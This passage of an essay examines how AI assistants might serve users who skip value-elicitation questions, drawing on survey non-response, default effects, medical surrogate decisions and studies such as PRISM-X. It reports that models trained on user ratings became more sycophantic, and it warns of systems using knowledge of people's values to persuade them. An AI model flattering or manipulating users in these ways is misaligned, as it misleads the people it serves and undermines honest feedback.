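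If he is right, the wording of an onboarding question could discourage people who have plenty to say from answering. "What principles should an AI follow?" sounds like a question for experts. A cleaner who leaves it blank might still have firm views on how a doctor or a housing officer should speak to her.

Counting "don't know" answers is also an unreliable way to find people who have no view. Laurison cites earlier studies in which listing "don't know" as an option led another 20 to 25 per cent of people to choose it. In others, 25 to 30 per cent gave opinions on issues that were extremely obscure or that the researchers had made up. A company should expect some of its completed forms to contain answers from people who had no view.

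### When the silent disagree with everyone else

Krell points out in *Silent Identities* that analysts often delete the people who said "not sure" or preferred not to say. Deleting them does little harm if they think like everyone else, but Berinsky (1999) argued in *The Two Faces of Public Opinion* that on some questions they don't.

In 1992 a national election survey asked Americans whether the government in Washington should see to it that black and white children went to the same schools. It first asked whether they had an opinion, and 35.3 per cent did not give one. Of the rest, 49.4 per cent supported the policy. Berinsky suspected that some opponents had kept quiet because they feared the interviewer would think they were racist, whatever their reasons for opposing it.

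To test this, Berinsky fitted two equations together. One predicted whether a person would answer, from facts such as education and interest in politics, and the other predicted what the answer would be. He then checked whether the errors in the two predictions were correlated. If silence had nothing to do with opinion, the correlation should have been about zero. It was 0.75, which means that people who were unexpectedly willing to answer were also unexpectedly likely to support integration. When he allowed for this, his estimate of support in the whole sample fell from 49.4 to 35.9 per cent.

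The size of that correction depends heavily on the model. An overall support figure of 35.9 per cent implies that only about 11 per cent of the people who gave no answer were in favour, which is a strong inference to make without their answers. Berinsky therefore tested the method on an election, where he could check the result. Before the 1989 election for mayor of New York, polls gave David Dinkins, who was black, a lead of 14 to 18 points over Rudolph Giuliani, who was white. Dinkins won by less than two points. Berinsky applied his model to a poll in which 14 per cent were undecided. It put Dinkins's share of the two-candidate vote at 55.3 per cent without the correction and 51.8 per cent with it, compared with an actual share of 51.2 per cent. One election can't rule out other causes of the polling error, such as voters changing their minds, but the match makes the result on schools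 more credible.

Berinsky's *Silent Voices* (2004) extended the argument to social welfare and the Vietnam War, and concluded that "don't know" answers often exclude particular interests from what counts as public opinion. The welfare findings had appeared in a 2002 article of the same title, which attributes the silence to a lack of resources more than to embarrassment. Poorer people are natural supporters of the welfare state, but they state fewer opinions about policy because they find it harder to form consistent ones. Polls then give too much weight to people who oppose expanding the welfare state. The Health Care Blog's *Whose Voice Is Missing in the Health Reform Debate?* reports that Berinsky and Margolis made the same argument about polls on health-care reform.

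So non-answers hid conservative opinions about schools and left-wing ones about welfare. A company therefore can't apply the same correction to every question. It has to ask who would find each question embarrassing and who would find it hard. A question about bluntness could be both embarrassing and hard. Someone who thinks a competent adult should welcome criticism may skip the question because she doesn't want to admit that she dreads being criticized.

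More recent evidence suggests that the distortion is often small. For *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien asked 4,810 Americans about eight policies in late 2022 and offered a random half of them a "don't know" option. Less informed people were more likely to use it. Offering it changed the overall balance of opinion on only some issues, generally by one to three percentage points. But the experiment took place online, with no interviewer to impress, and it measured only how the option changed the recorded answers. It couldn't show what people who chose "don't know" would have said after thinking the matter through.

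The same experiment gives a company good reason to offer "don't know" anyway. People who had the option and didn't use it were more confident in their answers. One participant, who could say "don't know" when first asked about the estate tax but not when asked again, told the researchers to consider the second answer "forced and therefore invalid". A sign-up form that requires an answer would store guesses like this one in people's profiles.

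### A default for 150 people

Suppose a company asks 1,000 new users whether they want blunt or gentle corrections (the numbers are invented). Of these, 850 answer, and 595 of those who answer (70 per cent) want blunt ones. The other 150 users give no usable answer. The company makes bluntness the default because most people want it.

Only 40 per cent of the silent users want bluntness, so the blunt default suits 60 of them and is wrong for 90. The company expected it to be wrong for 45, or 30 per cent, because it assumed the silent users were like the rest. A gentle default would have been wrong for 60.

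A better poll of the whole population wouldn't have prevented this mistake. Most users want bluntness whatever the 150 silent users think, since the share would be 59.5 per cent if none of the 150 wanted it and 74.5 per cent if they all did. The true figure is 65.5 per cent. But the 850 who answered get what they asked for, so the default affects only the 150, and the company needs to know what most of those 150 want.

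The company would do better still if it knew why these users skipped the question. Suppose that 50 of the 150 weren't interested, and that 70 per cent of them want bluntness, like the people who answered. The other 100 had trouble with the language or felt embarrassed, and only 25 per cent of them want it. The number who want bluntness is then 35 plus 25, or 60, as before. If the company could tell the two groups apart, it could give the first a blunt assistant and the second a gentle one. The wrong assistant would then go to 15 people in the first group and 25 in the second, or 40 in total, compared with 60 if everyone got a gentle one by default.

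Counting people also treats every mismatch as equally bad. If all 150 users get the same default, gentleness is better unless it harms a user who wanted bluntness more than one and a half times as much as bluntness harms a user who wanted gentleness. That could happen if gentle corrections were so mild that people missed them. A company would have to check that users still notice a mistake when the assistant points it out gently.

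### How strongly people stick to a default

A poor default matters more because people often don't change it. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each set compared people who would get an option unless they refused it with people who would get it only if they asked. In choices between two options, making one the default raised its uptake by 27 percentage points on average. Across all the results, the effect was 0.68 standard deviations.

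The results varied widely. In 46 cases the default clearly increased uptake, in ten it had no clear effect, and in two it reduced uptake. A company therefore can't use the average to predict the effect of its own default. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that unpublished failures had inflated the average, but they warn that one of their tests for this is unreliable when results differ so much.

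Researchers have disputed such averages for nudges in general, which are small changes in how options are presented. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, put the average effect at 0.04 standard deviations, which is close to zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects to treating that average as the main finding, and the research blog Data Colada argues that an average of such different studies is meaningless, whether or not it is corrected for publication bias. The disputed average covers many kinds of nudge, so it doesn't refute the evidence on defaults, but the objection to averaging also applies to the 27-point figure.

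Jachimowicz and colleagues discuss three reasons people keep a default. They may take it as a recommendation (endorsement), see it as what they already have (endowment), or want to avoid the effort of changing it (ease). Defaults had larger effects when they worked through endorsement or endowment. All three could apply to an assistant that is blunt by default. A new user may assume the company knows best, get used to the tone within a week, and never discover the setting.

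The effect of a default also depends on how long people have to decide. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) note that many studies had found no effect or a negative one. Combining four experiments with four pilot studies, they found that defaults had a larger effect when people had to decide quickly, and a trivial effect or none when people had longer. People usually rush through sign-up screens, so a default is likely to be powerful there. A user who returns to the question later, with more time, may well choose for herself.

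This research measures how many people end up with an option, not how many it suits. It also doesn't show how many of the 90 misfitted users would switch. If a third of them did, 60 would still have the wrong assistant. Those 60 would not be a random sample, because users who skipped the question in a hurry can find the setting later, while those who couldn't read it probably can't read the settings page either. Giving them more time to decide won't change that.

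### Whether the articulate get a better assistant

These findings suggest a serious objection to personalising assistants by asking users about their values. People who write well about themselves get an assistant that fits them, while everyone else gets one that follows the developer's values. This can happen even if the company doesn't intend it and the text box is free to all. Berinsky found that polls can reproduce the inequalities of other kinds of political participation, although they take no money and little effort to answer and were meant to give everyone an equal voice.

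An easier form may not fix this. Laurison notes that when American states made it easier to register and vote, people who already had advantages voted more regularly, while turnout among the disadvantaged barely rose. If some users feel the question isn't meant for people like them, shortening it won't change their minds.

How far this describes AI assistants depends on which users customise them, and neither the old political surveys nor PRISM can show that. Answering the question would require the share of users who fill in custom instructions, broken down by income, education, first language and disability. The companies know which users have filled them in but may not have this demographic information, and users who distrust the companies have reason not to provide it.

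A defender of asking could reply that the silent users may not be missing much, because a good default can serve people better than a poor description of themselves. The experiments described earlier support this reply. In both the predictions of PRISM ratings and the tests of CAPE, knowing what people in general want helped far more than information about the individual. Articulate people can also describe themselves badly. Someone who writes eloquently that she loves brutal honesty, but then dreads using the app because of it, would have been better off leaving the box empty.

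The reply is strongest for qualities that nearly everyone wants, such as accuracy and clear writing, because improving these helps the silent users as much as anyone. It is weaker where people disagree, such as over whether an AI system should sound human, because any single default will suit some users badly. In the PRISM data, "people in general" also means only the people who gave ratings. In the invented example, a company that studied its 850 answers carefully would still have chosen the wrong default for the other 150.

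A default can suit people without giving them a say in it, and how much that matters depends on why they didn't answer. If a user withholds her beliefs because she distrusts the company, giving her the default respects her decision. A user with no interest in the question has lost nothing he wanted. But the woman in Leeds wanted to answer and couldn't, so the charge of inequality applies to her even if she likes the assistant she gets.

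A company could test part of the reply. For a minor setting such as length, it could invite users who have stated a preference to join a trial, give a random half of them the default instead, and compare how satisfied the two halves are after a month. If they are about equally satisfied, a profile makes little difference for that setting, and users without one have lost little. But everyone in the trial would have managed to answer the question, so the company still couldn't conclude that the default suits the people who hadn't.

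## Serving users who give no usable answer

The company still has to choose an assistant for the 150 silent users. It can give them a default, show them examples, ask them again later, ask someone they trust, guess their values from those of similar people, or infer their values from their conversations. Doctors have the longest record of acting for people who left no usable answer, because they have to treat patients who are in a coma or have advanced dementia.

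### A default that does little harm

A cautious default is one whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. For example, an assistant could gently point out a user's errors that might cost him money or damage his health, and let small slips pass. A user who wants to hear about every slip would miss a few until he said so.

This suits people who chose not to answer, but it does less for people who wanted to answer and couldn't, because the company learns nothing about them.

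Users who give no answer can still benefit from other people's ratings. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues trained one model on ratings pooled from all PRISM participants and another that also adapted to each person. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the pooled model 4.3 points higher than the generic version, and adapting to the individual added only 1.5 points. Someone who had never rated anything could get most of the improvement if her tastes resembled those of the participants.

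But both trained models also flattered users more and disagreed with them less, as scored by another language model, and participants rated such replies higher. A company that builds its default from ratings may therefore end up with an assistant that agrees too readily, which would be a poor default for people who will never ask it to contradict them.

### Two sample replies

The company could also show silent users a blunt and a gentle correction of the same mistake, as it might with Ines, and let them choose. This suits people who can't put their values into words. It can also work for others. Someone with aphasia can point to a reply, and a blind user can listen to both. The woman who wants both honesty and kindness may find it easier to choose between two comments on one of her poems than to rank the two values.

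Someone with dementia might always choose the reply she saw last, so a single choice is weak evidence of what she prefers. To check, the company can show her pairs of replies to three different mistakes and vary which style comes first. If she always picks the second reply, she hasn't shown a preference for either style and should keep the default. If she picks the gentle reply every time, she probably prefers it, although a person choosing at random has a one in four chance of picking the same style all three times.

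### Waiting for a real case

The man who has never used an assistant may not recognise the right reply either, so the company should ask him later, once he has some experience. Medicine has mostly tried the opposite, asking people to decide about treatment years in advance.

A living will is a kind of advance directive in which people state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Another kind, the durable power of attorney, names somebody to decide for them. A 1990 American law requires medical institutions to tell patients about advance directives.

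*Enough* (Fagerlin and Schneider, 2004) argues that living wills have failed. For living wills to work as a policy, people must write them, know what they will want, and state it clearly. The document must reach whoever makes the decision, and that person must understand and follow it. Fagerlin and Schneider think these conditions are mostly unmet and can't be met.

They put the share of Americans with a living will at about 18 per cent. KFF Health News' *Living Wills Often Ignored* cites a 2004 survey by FindLaw, a legal information company, that found 36 per cent. By either figure, most people had none after decades of encouragement. All the dialysis patients in one study thought living wills were a good idea, but only 35 per cent had one.

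An empty form can reflect trust in someone else, not just ignorance. In two large studies of patients, 71 and 78 per cent preferred to leave the final decision about resuscitation to their family and doctor rather than have their own preferences followed. A company could offer "you decide" as an answer, but it shouldn't assume that people who skip the question trust the company as they trust their families.

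People who do write down their wishes may not have firm ones. Fagerlin and Schneider describe a study in which 201 elderly people considered the same treatment described in different ways. Twelve per cent wanted it when the description was negative, 18 per cent when the description used the wording of an existing advance directive, and 30 per cent when it was positive. Seventy-seven per cent changed their minds at least once. Across 11 other studies, preferences about life-sustaining treatment stayed the same 71 per cent of the time, over periods as short as two years.

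Even a patient's clear and stable wish may not reach the doctor or fit the situation. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (2026) cites a study in which patients' stated preferences matched the orders in their medical records only 30 per cent of the time. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) notes that advance directives often don't cover the circumstances a patient ends up in.

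Fagerlin and Schneider want to end the general policy of promoting living wills, but they don't want to abolish them. They can imagine recommending one to a patient whose medical situation is clear, whose crisis is close, and whose preferences are specific and strong. They don't object to powers of attorney.

An assistant can usually ask its users what they want when the question arises, whereas a hospital patient may be unconscious by then. If the company asks a new user after he makes his first real correction, he doesn't have to predict what he will want.

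However, an answer given in the middle of events may not last. In a small study of 18 pregnant women, preferences shifted towards avoiding pain once active labour began, then back towards avoiding anaesthesia next time after the birth. In another study, patients' desire for life-sustaining treatment fell after a hospital stay and had almost recovered three to six months later. If a user snaps "stop correcting me" an hour before a deadline, the assistant should stop for now, but the company should ask again on a calmer day before storing the request as a lasting preference.

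### Help from someone the user trusts

Asking later doesn't help someone who can't read the question. A friend could translate it for a woman who moved from Eritrea to Leeds, or a daughter could read it aloud to her father, who has dementia. Helping someone answer is different from answering for them, and research shows that relatives who answer for patients often get it wrong.

When American patients can't decide for themselves, doctors in most states turn to a surrogate, usually a relative. The surrogate is supposed to make the choice the patient would have made, a standard known as substituted judgment. To test how well this works, researchers ask people what they would want in hypothetical cases and ask their surrogates to predict the answers. In one case, a stroke has left the patient in a coma, unable to breathe without a machine and with little chance of waking. People are asked whether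 doctors should try to revive the patient if the heart stops.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports the results of a 2006 systematic review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates correctly predicted which treatment the patient would want about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than the next of kin the law would have appointed, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help.

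Later evidence is more mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) found that surrogates had a median accuracy of 71 per cent, with results ranging from 33 to 100 per cent. It includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. But *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older couples, reviews research suggesting that such discussions make surrogates less likely to say they don't know, without making them more accurate.

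Even high accuracy can be misleading. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 surrogates predicted whether a patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and 96 per cent were right. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so guessing yes for everyone would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused. A company should judge any method of guessing users' values by how well it works for users who differ from the majority.

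*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) found that surrogates believe they should follow their partner's wishes but can't entirely put their own aside. Similarly, a brother who hates criticism might choose gentle corrections for his sister. Surrogates may also make some mistakes because their attitude to risk differs from their partner's.

Accuracy isn't the only consideration, since many patients would rather leave the decision to people they trust. When someone helps a user answer an assistant's questions, the user should choose that helper where possible, and the helper should pass on the user's own answer before offering a guess. The company should also record whether the user or the helper answered. Some questions shouldn't go to a helper at all. The woman in Leeds, for example, might want to ask the assistant about leaving her husband,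 so he shouldn't decide what it remembers.

### A guess from similar people

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested whether a simple rule could replace the surrogate. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and surrogates 78.4 per cent. Both figures are higher than 68 per cent, probably because these scenarios were easier.

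The rule ignored the patient's age, religion and all other individual characteristics. It came from surveys of Americans in general, so its success is better evidence for a well-researched default than for guessing from someone's background. Shalowitz and colleagues expected such details to improve the predictions but lacked the data to test this. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea in 2014, proposing large surveys that would link people's treatment preferences to characteristics such as age, education and religious affiliation.

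CAPE did something similar for assistants, but with invented users. PRISM-X tested a cruder method on real people. It gave a model a description of each participant's background, in some cases with a summary of their preferences. Participants chose this personalised model's opening reply 17.7 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for a generic model. The personalised model's replies were shorter, which explains much of the difference, so the descriptions may not have done any harm, but there was no sign that they helped.

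Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's background and what they had written about their values and AI. After reading four of the participant's conversations, it identified the one that person liked best 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed far more often, at 69 per cent. GPT-4o is an old model, but it had the person's own words to work from.

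A company that guesses a user's values from those of similar people also has to decide who is similar. In the invented example, the 850 people who answered were a poor guide to the 150 who didn't. Users who skipped the question at first and answered it later, perhaps after seeing it in their own language, would be a better one.

Critics of preference prediction in medicine object that even an accurate guess of this kind fails to respect the patient. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026), whose title refers to a later, personalised kind of predictor, argues that decisions should reflect the patient's own values, not correlations with race, age or socioeconomic status. For example, a predictor might correctly guess that a devout woman would refuse a treatment, but base that guess only on what most women of her age and faith would choose and not on her own reasons.

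Defenders can reply that doctors have to do something, and that a patient who can't speak is better off with the treatment she would have chosen. But this reply combines two claims that *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates in its account of substituted judgment, that the patient would have made a particular decision and that doctors ought to act on it. Better data can support only the first. Shalowitz and colleagues themselves leave open whether what is decided matters more than who decides.

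In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 surrogates who had made these decisions supported using predictors, but surrogates generally thought they should decide how treatment decisions are made. The other five wouldn't use a predictor because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient. Some surrogates worried that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minorities.

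The objection is stronger for an assistant than for a hospital, because the company can usually ask. If the company gives the woman in Leeds gentle corrections because it thinks Eritrean women like them, it makes a claim about her that a default would not, and she may resent that claim even if it is true. The company can use data about similar people to choose a default for everyone who skips the question, but it has little reason to sort them by ethnicity or religion.

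### Values inferred from conversation

A predictor could instead use what the individual has said and written. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed training a language model on material by or about the patient. Their reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), cites an early prototype by other researchers that was accurate up to 70.6 per cent of the time, about as often as relatives are.

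Two of the prototype's developers, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, had earlier argued that respect for autonomy requires understanding the reasoning behind a patient's preferences, which such a system couldn't do. Earp and colleagues reply that whether it could depends on what counts as understanding. They admit that nobody can fully validate a prediction about a patient who can no longer speak. They also discuss a suggestion that the system draft an advance directive for the person to correct or approve while still able to, which would avoid much of this difficulty. But the choice blindness experiments suggest that such approval is weak evidence.

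In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied how AI users react to such a portrait of themselves. Twenty people chatted for about a month with "Day", a chatbot based on Claude Sonnet 4 that acted as a friend and had no instructions to find out about their values. Participants sent it 159 messages on average and also filled in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire.

AI personas then answered five questions as if they were the participant. One question was about wealth, one was about community versus individual freedom, and the other three were questions the participant said they would ask a potential friend. One persona drew on the chats and another on the 19 value scores from the questionnaire. For comparison, a third had random values and a fourth had views opposite to the participant's. Participants rated each answer from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me") without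 knowing which persona had given it. The researchers converted the average ratings to percentages, with 1 as 0 per cent and 6 as 100.

| Source of the persona | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Chats with Day | 77% |
| Questionnaire | 73% |
| Random values | 51% |
| Opposite of the person's views | 35% |

These percentages don't show how often a persona was right, since even a persona with random values scored 51. The persona built from chats scored only 4 points higher than the one built from the questionnaire, or 0.2 on the original scale, and with 20 people that difference could easily be chance. The ratings also depended on both what a persona said and how it sounded, and the persona built from chats could copy the participant's style. One participant recognised her own phrases but found the answers "too calculated" to sound like a person.

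A language model also used the chats to predict each participant's answers to the questionnaire. On average, it matched the answer exactly 30.1 per cent of the time and came within one point 63.6 per cent of the time. Two random answers on a six-point scale would match 17 per cent of the time and be within one point of each other 44 per cent of the time. The model therefore did better than chance, but by less than the 63.6 per cent figure alone suggests. For the value of thinking for oneself, it came within one point 75 per cent of the time, but its agreement beyond chance was almost zero. Most participants probably rated that value highly, so a high guess was usually close.

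For silent users, the most relevant mistake is that the model treated silence as indifference. One participant had rated living in a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because he had never talked about it. Another rated caring for nature 6 and again the model gave it 2. The model sometimes misread topics that did come up, inferring that a third participant didn't care about wealth partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. In other cases it used indirect evidence better. It correctly gave another participant a 5 for national security, based on his strategy games, his reading about AI risk and his plans for law school.

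### When people doubt themselves

Participants could read the model's explanation for each rating, which it wrote in the first person and often in their own style. The man whose concern for national security the model had missed had not mentioned it. When he read that this was "not really something I think about", he decided that the model was right and that he just didn't think about it.

In a blind comparison of two charts, 15 of the 20 participants chose the one from their own questionnaire as the better picture of their values, and five chose the model's. Some had good reasons to doubt their own answers. One woman realised that she had misread questions about leadership, and a man found that he had misunderstood some items, which both could check by rereading the questions. A Korean participant said that people in her country tend to choose the middle of a scale, and that she might answer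 more like the model if she took the questionnaire again, which she could test. The man who changed his mind about national security relied only on a fluent explanation.

*AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, March 2026) returns to these reactions and reports that some participants revised their view of themselves on the spot, and that several noticed it happening. The paper calls this automation bias, meaning too much trust in a machine's output. The term fits the man above better than it fits people who found a real mistake. The paper also warns of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its knowledge of people's values to persuade them. It calls for studies of at least a year to find out whether AI descriptions help people settle on a stable view of themselves or trap them in an echo chamber.

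The existing study doesn't settle that question or show how well the method would work for silent users. Its participants were in their twenties, came from the researchers' personal and professional networks, and were often going through changes such as a new degree or a move abroad. They were paid for at least four hours. All of them could fill in a long questionnaire in English, so none had the difficulty answering that inference is supposed to work around. Newer models might make better inferences, but they would still lack evidence about people who say little.

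The method may also work less well in some languages. One participant stopped writing to Day in Mongolian because its Mongolian seemed unnatural. The woman in Leeds might have a similar problem in Tigrinya, a language widely spoken in Eritrea. If she switched to simple English, the model would have less information about her.

Many people also dislike the idea of having their preferences inferred. In PRISM-X, participants rated six ways of personalising an AI system on usefulness, comfort and user control. Methods that ask people for their preferences or ratings averaged 74.2 out of 100 for acceptability, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences without asking. Participants liked stated preferences and ratings of replies best, and physiological responses and psychological characteristics least. Using past chats ranked in between, as participants thought it was useful but felt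 it left them less in control.

Yun and colleagues found a similar split. Seventy per cent of their participants didn't feel uneasy about seeing the AI analyse their conversations, but 85 per cent were concerned about companies building value profiles. Participants in both studies had agreed to answer researchers' questions, so they may like questions more than most people do. Still, inference is the worst fallback for the user who withheld her religion because she distrusts the company, since the system would be trying to work out what she had refused to disclose.

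### Choosing a fallback

The company should first compare the harm of a wrong guess with the annoyance of asking. Suppose it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a silent user wants small mistakes left alone. On an invented scale, asking would bother her by 1 point and a wrong guess by 2. Guessing that she wants them left alone would bother her by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points on average, which is less than asking would, so the company can guess.

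Now suppose she mentions a dangerous dose of painkillers. She loses 100 points if the assistant says nothing when she would have wanted a warning, and 5 if it warns her when she would have preferred silence. Even with a 70 per cent chance that she would prefer silence, her average loss is 0.3 × 100 = 30 points if the assistant says nothing and 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points if it warns her, so it should warn her.

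The company needs to know why a user didn't answer, and it can't reliably tell from an empty box. It could put a few buttons beside the question, such as "show me examples", "ask me later", "use another language", "I'd like someone to help me" and "skip". Each button leads to a suitable fallback without requiring an explanation. If the user ignores them all, the company should assume she has declined and give her the default.

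With her permission, the company could also use her conversations to decide what to ask. If she often asks the assistant to soften its comments, the company can show her a blunt reply and a gentle one and let her choose. It shouldn't infer anything from subjects she hasn't mentioned.

The table applies this to each reason for silence. In the high-stakes column, the assistant warns people about serious harm unless they have clearly asked it not to. No experiment has tested the whole procedure, so the company should check it with users who gave no answer at first.

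| Reason for silence | Little at stake, such as tone or small slips | Much at stake, such as health or money |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of interest | Default, with a setting that is easy to find | Warn, then ask one short question about the case |
| Distrust | Default, with no inference from chats | Warn, and ask only about this case without storing the answer |
| No settled view | Default, then a question after a few real examples | Ask when the case arises, and again on another day before storing the answer |
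| Conflicting values | Two sample replies for the task at hand | Ask case by case, without storing a general ranking |
| A value without words for it | Two sample replies | Several pairs of replies in varied order, repeated on another day |
| Trouble with the language or form | A translated, spoken or simpler question | An interpreter or a helper the user chooses, with the user deciding |
| Cognitive disability | Short choices, with a trusted helper if wanted | The same help, but keep the warnings unless the answers are clear and consistent |

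## Turning answers into behaviour and keeping them open to change

Suppose Ines has settled on one sentence for her profile, in her own words: "Be honest about my work, but don't humiliate me." To get a language model to act on it, the company can show the model this sentence whenever she writes, or train a model on her ratings of its replies.

### Showing the model or training it

A model's context is all the text it processes before it produces a reply. When Ines asks whether a report is ready to send, the company's software adds her profile and some general instructions to her message. If all goes well, the reply points out that two totals on page three don't match, without remarking on how obvious the mistake is. The model itself hasn't changed. Ines can read the sentence in her profile that shaped the reply, and if she deletes it, her next conversation will start without it. ChatGPT's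 custom instructions work this way.

Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine which words it produces. Ines's sentence plays no part in this. The company needs pairs of replies to the same message, with one that she rated higher than the other. Under direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method, a program adjusts the parameters to increase this quantity, averaged over all the pairs:

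log σ(β × [log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B))])

A is the reply she preferred and B is the other one. π₀ is the probability that the original model would write a reply, and π is the probability after training. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β limits how far the model drifts from the original. Suppose training makes the model twice as likely to write A and half as likely to write B. The square brackets then contain log 2 − log ½, or 1.39. With β at 0.5, σ gives 0.67, up from 0.5 before training.

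Kirk and colleagues adapted one model to many people for PRISM-X by giving each PRISM participant ten "soft tokens", lists of numbers that the model processes as if they were ten extra words in front of the message. They trained each person's tokens on that person's ratings while also adjusting the parameters that everyone shares. They gave half the weight in training to a version of the formula that ignored who had given the rating, which produced a generic set of soft tokens for newcomers.

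A model trained on ratings therefore learns what Ines rewards. If she gives a thumbs-down to most replies that contradict her, the model will learn to contradict her less, even though her profile asks for honesty. She can't find this out by reading ten lists of numbers.

### Four models compared blind

PRISM-X, which came out in May 2026, tested both methods on the people whose ratings had trained the models. Each of the 530 returning participants talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. They did this once for each of four subjects: one of their choice, one that mattered to them, one that was controversial, and their emotional wellbeing.

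| Model | First reply chosen as best | Rating after the conversation, compared with the generic model (0–100 scale) | Average length of first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on pooled ratings and adapted to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | 355 characters |
| Trained on pooled ratings only | 28.5% | +4.3 | 355 characters |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | 306 characters |
| Given a written description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 | 262 characters |

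Training worked better than written descriptions, but most of the gain came from pooled ratings. When participants ranked the models after full conversations, the difference between the individually adapted model and the pooled one was not statistically significant. Asked the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, participants offered 43 cents more for the individually adapted model than for the generic one, and 33 cents more for the pooled model than for the generic one, though no money changed hands. Individual data might help more if there were more of it, since each person had contributed only about half a dozen conversations two years earlier. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that pooled training can adapt to people indirectly, because those who ask similar questions may like similar replies.

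Reply length explains part of these results. An extra 100 characters in a first reply raised its odds of being chosen by 57%. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the individually adapted model kept a significant lead over the generic one, but the pooled model lost much of its advantage.

The experiment tested onboarding answers only indirectly. For half the participants, the written description contained only facts such as age, gender and employment. For the other half, it also included what they had written in 2023 about how an AI system should behave, and GPT-4o's summary of their past choices. This second version, the closest to Ines's profile, had an average rating of 59, compared with 52 for the first. The individually adapted model averaged 65, which was 5.8 points above the generic model, so the generic model must have averaged about 59 too. On this rough comparison, the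 fuller descriptions did about as well as the generic model, and descriptions with only demographic facts did worse.

Kirk and colleagues call the differences between the versions minimal and mostly report the versions together. They used fairly small models and did not try to find the best wording for the descriptions. They expect this method to work better in the leading assistants.

### Flattery and simulated users

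To measure flattery, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the replies from 1 to 10 on several traits. The trained models scored 0.50 points higher than the others on sycophancy, which covered flattery, excessive agreement and avoiding disagreement. They also scored 0.63 points higher on relationship-seeking, defined as acting like a friend or claiming shared experiences, and 0.46 points higher on giving specific answers.

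With length held constant, each extra point of specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by the increases in scores suggests that specificity added about 2 points to the trained models' ratings, and that sycophancy and relationship-seeking together added almost as much. This is a rough estimate, because something else could have raised both the scores and the ratings. But it means a good part of what participants liked is the opposite of what Ines asked for.

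In conversations with the trained models, a more sycophantic message from either the participant or the model also tended to bring a more sycophantic reply from the other. The experiment took about 52 minutes per person, so it can't show whether people would tire of the flattery or come to depend on it.

A company could first try out a model on simulated users, as CAPE's developers did. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the people did, except that in one version they swapped the top two. They were much worse at matching individual participants' choices. GPT-4o picked a participant's favourite 40 per cent of the time when it read that person's conversations, and 32 per cent when it held its own. In its own conversations, it ranked the model listed first as the best 45 per cent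 of the time and the one listed last 7 per cent, while people's choices were spread almost evenly across the positions.

The simulated users also avoided subjects that real participants raised, such as abortion or Israel and Palestine, and they flattered the models far more than people did. A company might still use simulation to reject a bad model, but shouldn't rely on it to find out whether a model treats Ines as she asked. Better simulators than GPT-4o now exist, but Kirk and colleagues did not test them.

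### Following a preference through a long conversation

Ines's sentence does no good if the model ignores it twenty messages later. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models follow preferences stated earlier in a conversation. Its benchmark, PrefEval, contains 1,000 preferences, each paired with a later request, with unrelated exchanges from real chats in between. In one example, a user says he doesn't like jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans, where an ordinary answer would probably recommend jazz.

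After ten exchanges, most of the models followed a plainly stated preference less than 10 per cent of the time. A one-sentence reminder to consider the user's preferences often helped a great deal. On restaurant recommendations for travellers, it raised Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 7 to 91 per cent, and OpenAI's o1-preview from 50 to 98. Gemini could evidently still find the preference, but rarely used it without the reminder. After 300 exchanges, the reminder no longer helped Gemini, which scored 5 per cent, while o1-preview still reached 98.

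PersonaMem, a benchmark that Bowen Jiang and colleagues released a few months later, was harder because users' tastes and circumstances changed over time. The leading models of early 2025 picked the reply that suited the user's current situation only about half the time. All these models are now long out of date, but the results show that storing an answer doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. A company would have to check this again with each new model.

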